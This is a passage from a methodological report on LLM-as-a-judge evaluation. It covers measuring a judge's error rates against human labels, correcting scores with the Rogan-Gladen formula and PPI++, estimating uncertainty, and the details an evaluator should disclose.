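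Averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share, and counting effective votes doesn't always reveal it. Correlations aren't affected by each judge's average score, so three judges that all score one point too low can look independent. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) graded diagnoses by ten models by averaging scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. The three judges agreed closely with one another and fairly well with medical experts, but they were consistently stricter than the experts. The researchers could detect this only because they had 300 expert scores for comparison.

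## Comparing a judge with human labels and correcting the score

Human labels can expose a mistake that every judge on a panel makes, and an evaluator can also use them to correct a score. People grade a sample of the answers, and the evaluator compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. The evaluator then uses the judge's error rates on the sample to work out how far to adjust its results on the rest.

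### Drawing the sample

A judge's error rates depend on the subject and on the model that wrote the answers, so the human-labeled sample used to correct a score needs the same mix of subjects and models as the answers that were scored. Han and colleagues took about 300 to 350 questions from each of six datasets and had four models answer them.

The simplest way to choose answers for human labeling is at random, but a random sample contains few failures when the model under test is good. If 90% of the model's answers are correct, a sample of 200 will include only about 20 wrong ones. A true-fail rate of 70% measured on those 20 would have a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points. Some evaluators therefore choose a sample that covers each outcome. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models hold or abandon a position under attack, checked its judge on 152 items spread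 across the models and both outcomes.

When people label a larger share of the answers a judge failed than of those it passed, the labels need to be weighted. Suppose that 769 of a model's 1,000 answers are correct, and that the judge passes 95% of the correct answers and fails 70% of the 231 wrong ones. It then passes 800 answers and fails 200. If people label 100 answers from each group and the evaluator counts them without weighting, the estimated true-pass rate is 83% instead of 95%, and the estimated true-fail rate is 90% instead of 70%. These estimates are wrong because the sample contains half of the failed answers but only an eighth of the passed ones. Counting each labeled pass eight times and each labeled fail twice restores the correct rates.

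### When the people disagree

Human graders also disagree with each other, so a judge's measured agreement can depend on which human label is counted. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Agreeing with at least one expert is an easy standard to meet, because each additional expert gives the judge another chance of a match.

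Researchers often compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts labelled the same items as the judge. On whether a model had relied on memorised knowledge, the judge's kappa against the experts' combined label was 0.77, and kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. This comparison slightly favours the judge, because a combined label is less noisy than one expert's. The paper also compares the judge with each expert separately, which is fairer, and finds kappas of 0.66 to 0.88 across its three measures.

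If human annotators agree poorly with each other, a judge that matches their level of agreement has given only weak evidence of its accuracy. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, two annotators labelled the same 30 items with a kappa of only 0.395, while the judge's kappa with them was between 0.405 and 0.469. Most of the disagreements concerned partial retreats, so the category itself may be unclear. The judge did no worse than a person here, but the human labels aren't reliable enough to correct its scores.

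Even a few human mistakes can make a judge's true-fail rate look much too low. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, that people mislabel 5% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones, and that the judge is perfect. People will label 140 answers as wrong, of which 95 are wrong and 45 are correct. The judge fails only 95 of these 140, so its measured true-fail rate is 68%. Collecting several labels per answer reduces this problem, but the evaluator needs to decide before labelling begins how to settle disagreements. Using a single annotator can't reveal any disagreements between people. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) reports 98.8% agreement on 720 items, but one of its authors supplied all the human labels, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

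### What one agreement figure hides

Norman and colleagues compared their 21 judges' verdicts with the labels in three benchmarks and found that raw agreement overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad ones. Agreement exceeded kappa by an average of 38.6 percentage points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. Part of the MT-Bench gap probably comes from ties, which the agreement figure leaves out.

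The choice of benchmark also affects which judge looks best. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and second to last on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench. Ranks on MT-Bench mean little because only 13.5 points separated the highest and lowest of the 21 judges, compared with 60.4 points on JudgeBench.

Correlation with human scores has a different weakness, because a judge that is consistently too harsh can still correlate highly with them. Han and colleagues tested 54 judges, and 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Only 27 of those 36 also agreed with individual annotators about as closely as the annotators agreed with one another.

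None of these overall figures shows whether the judge treats every contestant alike. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured error rates separately for two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. The benchmark's answer key, rather than people, supplied the true labels. The agreement column follows from the published rates:

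| Subject | Model | True-pass rate | True-fail rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gemma 3 | 88.7% | 50.9% | 79% |
| Mathematics | Qwen 2.5 | 94.7% | 56.9% | 85% |
| Biology | Gemma 3 | 74.6% | 34.8% | 65% |
| Biology | Qwen 2.5 | 98.8% | 39.5% | 82% |

The overall agreement rate of about 79% doesn't show that the judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct biology answers and almost none of Qwen's. Some of those rejections may be fair, because the answer key counts a correct option as right even if the model reached it by faulty reasoning.

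*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) calculates how far such differences can distort a model's score. If a judge agrees with the true labels on a share *r* of a model's answers, the model's score can be too high or too low by up to 1 − *r*. At 90% agreement, one model could gain 10 points and another lose 10, so without further information, only a lead of more than 20 points would guarantee that the higher-scoring model is better. Leading models often differ by a few points or less, and guaranteeing their ranking would then require agreement above 99% for each model.

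A judge's scores can even rank models in the reverse order of their accuracy. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and grades other models' answers by whether they match its own. Model X gets the same 80 right and 5 more. The judge passes the 80, fails the 5, and passes the 15 that both got wrong, so X scores 95. Model Y gets the same 80 right and 15 more, but scores only 85, 10 points below X, even though it answered 10 more questions correctly.

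### Deriving the corrected score

A judge's raw pass rate mixes two groups, the correct answers that it passes and the wrong answers that it passes by mistake. Let *θ* be the true share of correct answers, *q*₁ the true-pass rate and *q*₀ the true-fail rate. The raw pass rate *p* is then

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Collecting the terms in *θ* gives

$$p = \theta(q_0 + q_1 - 1) + 1 - q_0$$

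and solving for *θ* gives the corrected score:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They treat the human label as correct and assume that annotators agree or settle their differences by a fixed rule.

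When *q*₁ is 0.90 and *q*₀ is 0.70, the raw score is too high for any model whose true score is below 75% and too low for any model above that. This judge therefore makes weak and strong models look more alike than they are.

The two rates can also differ between models. Suppose model A has a raw score of 80% and model B one of 78%. The judge passes 95% of correct answers from both, but it fails 70% of A's wrong answers and 90% of B's. The corrected scores are

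$$\theta_A = \frac{0.80 + 0.70 - 1}{0.70 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.50}{0.65} \approx 76.9\%$$

$$\theta_B = \frac{0.78 + 0.90 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.68}{0.85} = 80.0\%$$

B is now ahead. A's wrong answers may simply be harder to spot, for example because they are more fluent.

An evaluator who pooled the labels and used a true-fail rate of 0.80 for both models would get corrected scores of 80.0% for A and 77.3% for B. This keeps the models in the wrong order and widens A's apparent lead from 2 points to 2.7. Using the same rates for both models cannot reverse their order, as long as the judge passes correct answers more often than wrong ones, because every score gets the same straight-line adjustment.

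### Counting both sources of uncertainty

The corrected score depends on three estimates, and each has its own sampling error. The raw pass rate comes from *n* test answers, the true-pass rate from the *m*₁ correct answers in the labelled sample, and the true-fail rate from its *m*₀ wrong ones. The approximate variance of the corrected score is

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

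The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side. Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each of the judge's rates, and adjust the pass rate similarly. These adjustments make the interval more reliable in small samples.

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers from model A and people label another 200 chosen at random, finding about 154 correct and 46 wrong. A's raw score has a margin of error of ±2.5 points, but its corrected score has a margin of ±7.3. B's corrected margin is ±4.9 points, and the margin for the difference between the models is ±8.8. B's corrected score is 3.1 points higher than A's, which is well within that margin, so this evaluation doesn't establish that B is better, and A's lead in the raw scores can't be trusted either.

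Having the judge grade more answers hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number, A's margin would shrink only to ±6.2 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample. For a 3.1-point difference to be statistically significant, each model would need about 1,130 human labels.

Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with *q*₀ at 0.70 and *q*₁ at 0.90, using 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones. They ran 10,000 trials at each of 21 true scores from 0% to 100%. The corrected intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few true scores where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

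The researchers then used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same comparisons, and the researchers repeatedly used a random tenth of the votes to correct its results on the other nine-tenths. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models tested, and its intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals spanned 18 to 27 points, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

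With so much uncertainty, an evaluator might do better to ignore the judge and average the human labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than that average, assuming unlimited judged answers. If the judge's true-pass and true-fail rates are equal, both must be above about 85% for a model whose true score is 50%, and above about 93% for one whose true score is 90%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

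### Where the correction fails

The denominator of the formula, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is called Youden's *J* and measures how well the judge separates correct answers from wrong ones. If a judge passes 60% of correct answers and fails 40% of wrong ones, *J* is zero. That judge passes 60% of answers of either kind, so every model gets a raw score of 60% and no formula can recover the true scores. When *J* is 0.1, an error of one point in the raw score moves the corrected score by ten points.

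Using one model's error rates to correct another's score adds a separate problem. If the evaluator corrects model A's score with rates measured on model B, the error in A's score is

$$\frac{\theta_A\,(q_{1A} - q_{1B}) - (1-\theta_A)(q_{0A} - q_{0B})}{J_B}$$

A small *J* magnifies any mismatch between the two models. In simulations where one model was truly 5 points better, Fiedler set *J* at 0.3 for one model and gradually raised it for the other. By the time the two values differed by 0.3, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores.

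Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 gave similar results with real answers. These figures show Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets. The shared correction used rates measured only on Qwen's answers:

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
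| Shared correction | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate corrections | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

The models were almost tied in mathematics, but both the raw scores and the shared correction showed Qwen ahead by a statistically significant margin. In biology, both methods ranked the models in the wrong order. Separate corrections avoided these false results, but their intervals were too wide to be useful, especially in biology, where *J* was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers.

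In biology, an evaluator would have had some warning because *J* differed clearly between the models. In mathematics, *J* was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, but the interval for the difference included zero. A non-significant difference in *J* therefore doesn't justify using the same rates for both models, particularly when their scores are close.

Getting the difference between two models' scores right doesn't prove that the judge is accurate either. On law questions, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when only 33% and 31% were correct. Gemma's lead in the judge's raw scores was 2.5 points, close to its true lead of 2.6, because the judge overrated both models by nearly the same amount.

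### Assuming only a range for the judge's errors

With few labels, the estimated rates can be far from the true ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits each rate to a plausible range instead of relying on a single estimate.

Knowing only the ranges of the judge's error rates leaves the corrected score uncertain. If model A's raw score is 80%, the true-pass rate is between 90% and 100%, and the true-fail rate is between 60% and 80%, the corrected score could be anywhere from 67% to 86%. The researchers narrow this down with maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed data most probable. They use the human labels and the judge's verdicts together to estimate the true score and both error rates at once, while keeping the rates within their ranges.

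The ranges come from the labelled sample. If people found 40 wrong answers and the judge caught 28 of them, the default range for the true-fail rate is about 61% to 77%. These are 75% intervals, so each has roughly a one-in-four chance of missing the true rate. A range that misses it biases the score. Shen and colleagues accept that risk to reduce random error.

The gain is fairly small. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all answers alike, which is roughly the effect of having 10% more labels. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence and used separate error rates for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%. The improvements were largest when there were few human labels.

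### Prediction-powered estimates

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, corrects the score without estimating the two error rates. It takes the judge's average on the unlabelled answers, then adds the human average minus the judge's average on the labelled ones. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers, it passes 81% and people pass 77%. The estimate is 80 + (77 − 81), or 76%.

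If the judge is poor, the adjustment can add more noise than it removes. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human average and gives the judge's results a weight *λ*:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human average} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's average on unlabelled answers} - \text{judge's average on labelled answers})$$

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The evaluator chooses the *λ* that gives the smallest variance, so a judge unrelated to the human labels gets a *λ* near zero. In the example, a *λ* of 0.5 would give 77 + 0.5 × (80 − 81), or 76.5%.

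These are the 95% margins, in percentage points, that the standard formulas give for models A and B, with 200 random human labels and 1,000 other judged answers per model:

| Method | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.8 | ±5.5 | ±8.1 |
| Correction by error rates | ±7.3 | ±4.9 | ±8.8 |
| PPI++ | ±4.6 | ±3.7 | ±5.9 |

PPI++ is the most precise of the three, but it couldn't confirm a lead of 3.1 points. It was also the most dependable method in Fiedler's tests. With twice the basic labelling budget, it estimated Gemma's lead in mathematics at −0.7 points, and its interval included the true value of +0.3. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at +14.2 points instead of +4.8, and its interval excluded the true value.

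The method needs labelled answers from each model under test, and they must resemble the unlabelled ones. Lee and colleagues showed that the estimate can be wrong when they don't. Suppose a judge has a true-fail rate of 0.70 and a true-pass rate of 0.90, and that 75% of the labelled answers are correct but only 50% of the test answers are. The judge passes 75% of the labelled answers, which matches the share that are correct, so its score appears to need no adjustment. It passes 60% of the test answers, and the basic prediction-powered estimate stays at 60%. The formula based on error rates gives the correct 50%.

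That formula works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled set and the new one. The rates may change if the new set contains subtler mistakes, and in Fiedler's data they differed between models answering the same questions. An evaluator who can label a fresh random sample of each model's answers usually has good reason to prefer PPI++. Correcting by error rates is more useful when the evaluator has to reuse old labels for a new test set and a small check shows that the rates still hold.

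### How much labelling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues asked how far any correction of this kind could reduce the need for human labels. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the answer depends on the correlation *ρ* between its verdicts and the true labels. At best, each human label becomes worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. They proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, *ρ*² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

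Suppose, for example, that a model gets 95 of 100 answers right, and 95 of the judge's 100 verdicts are also right. The judge is most useful if it catches all five wrong answers, so that its five errors are all correct answers it marks wrong. Half of its ten failing verdicts are then false alarms. *ρ*² is about 0.47, and each human label is worth about 1.9 labels used without the judge.

This limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge. In experiments on the benchmarks MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings of more than half, and only when one of the strongest models of the time graded much weaker ones. A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily save more. The judge in the two-model example is right on 89% of A's answers, well above A's own score of 77%, but *ρ*² is 0.47 there too.

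The theorem covers unbiased corrections, so a method that accepts some bias, such as the one by Shen and colleagues, could in principle do better. It also concerns the precision of an overall score, and a judge can still be useful for finding individual answers that people should look at.

### Passing uncertain items to people

Evaluators can also have people grade the items where the judge's confidence is lowest. They can use labelled examples to find a confidence threshold above which the judge agrees with people often enough, keep the verdicts above it, and have people grade the rest. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) proposes a related system in which a cheaper judge grades first and uncertain items go to stronger models instead of people. The system aims to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with human labels.

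The threshold needs a safety margin. If the judge agrees with people on 190 of 200 labelled items above the threshold, the observed agreement rate is 95%, but the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is above about 92%. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best-looking one lowers that confidence unless the calculation accounts for the search.

Escalation works only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong, which was not true of many of the judges that Tian and colleagues tested. Even with a guaranteed rate of agreement with people, the score can be biased. Suppose the judge grades 800 of 1,000 answers, with 95% of its verdicts right, and people grade the other 200 perfectly. If all 40 of the judge's errors favour the contestant, the contestant's score is 4 percentage points too high.

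Labels from the escalated items can't correct this, because those are the items on which the judge was least confident. The evaluator also needs labels for a random sample of the confident verdicts. The version by Shen and colleagues that groups answers by confidence is similar, since people label some answers in every group.

### What to disclose

Fiedler and Norman and colleagues both give checklists for evaluators. Together with the evidence on human disagreement, they suggest that a published score needs the following details:

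- **The score:** whether it is raw or corrected, and by which method.
- **The human labels:** how many there are for each model, how the evaluator chose the items and weighted them, how many people labelled each one, how often they agreed, and who settled disagreements.
- **The judge's errors:** the true-pass and true-fail rates for each contestant, with intervals. For a comparison, this includes the difference in *J* and a reason for any rates that the contestants share.
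- **The interval:** which sources of uncertainty it covers. If the models answered the same questions, the calculation should compare them question by question.
- **The judge's stability:** the results of the swap test and of at least three identical runs, with stored responses switched off so that the judge really grades each item again. Norman and colleagues also recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.

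When these figures look bad, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than picking the method that gives the best result. For models A and B, the evaluator would report that the judge passed 80% of A's answers and 78% of B's, and that in samples of 200 human labels per model it caught 70% of A's mistakes and 90% of B's. The corrected scores are 76.9% (±7.3) for A and 80.0% (±4.9) for B, so the evaluation doesn't show which model is better.
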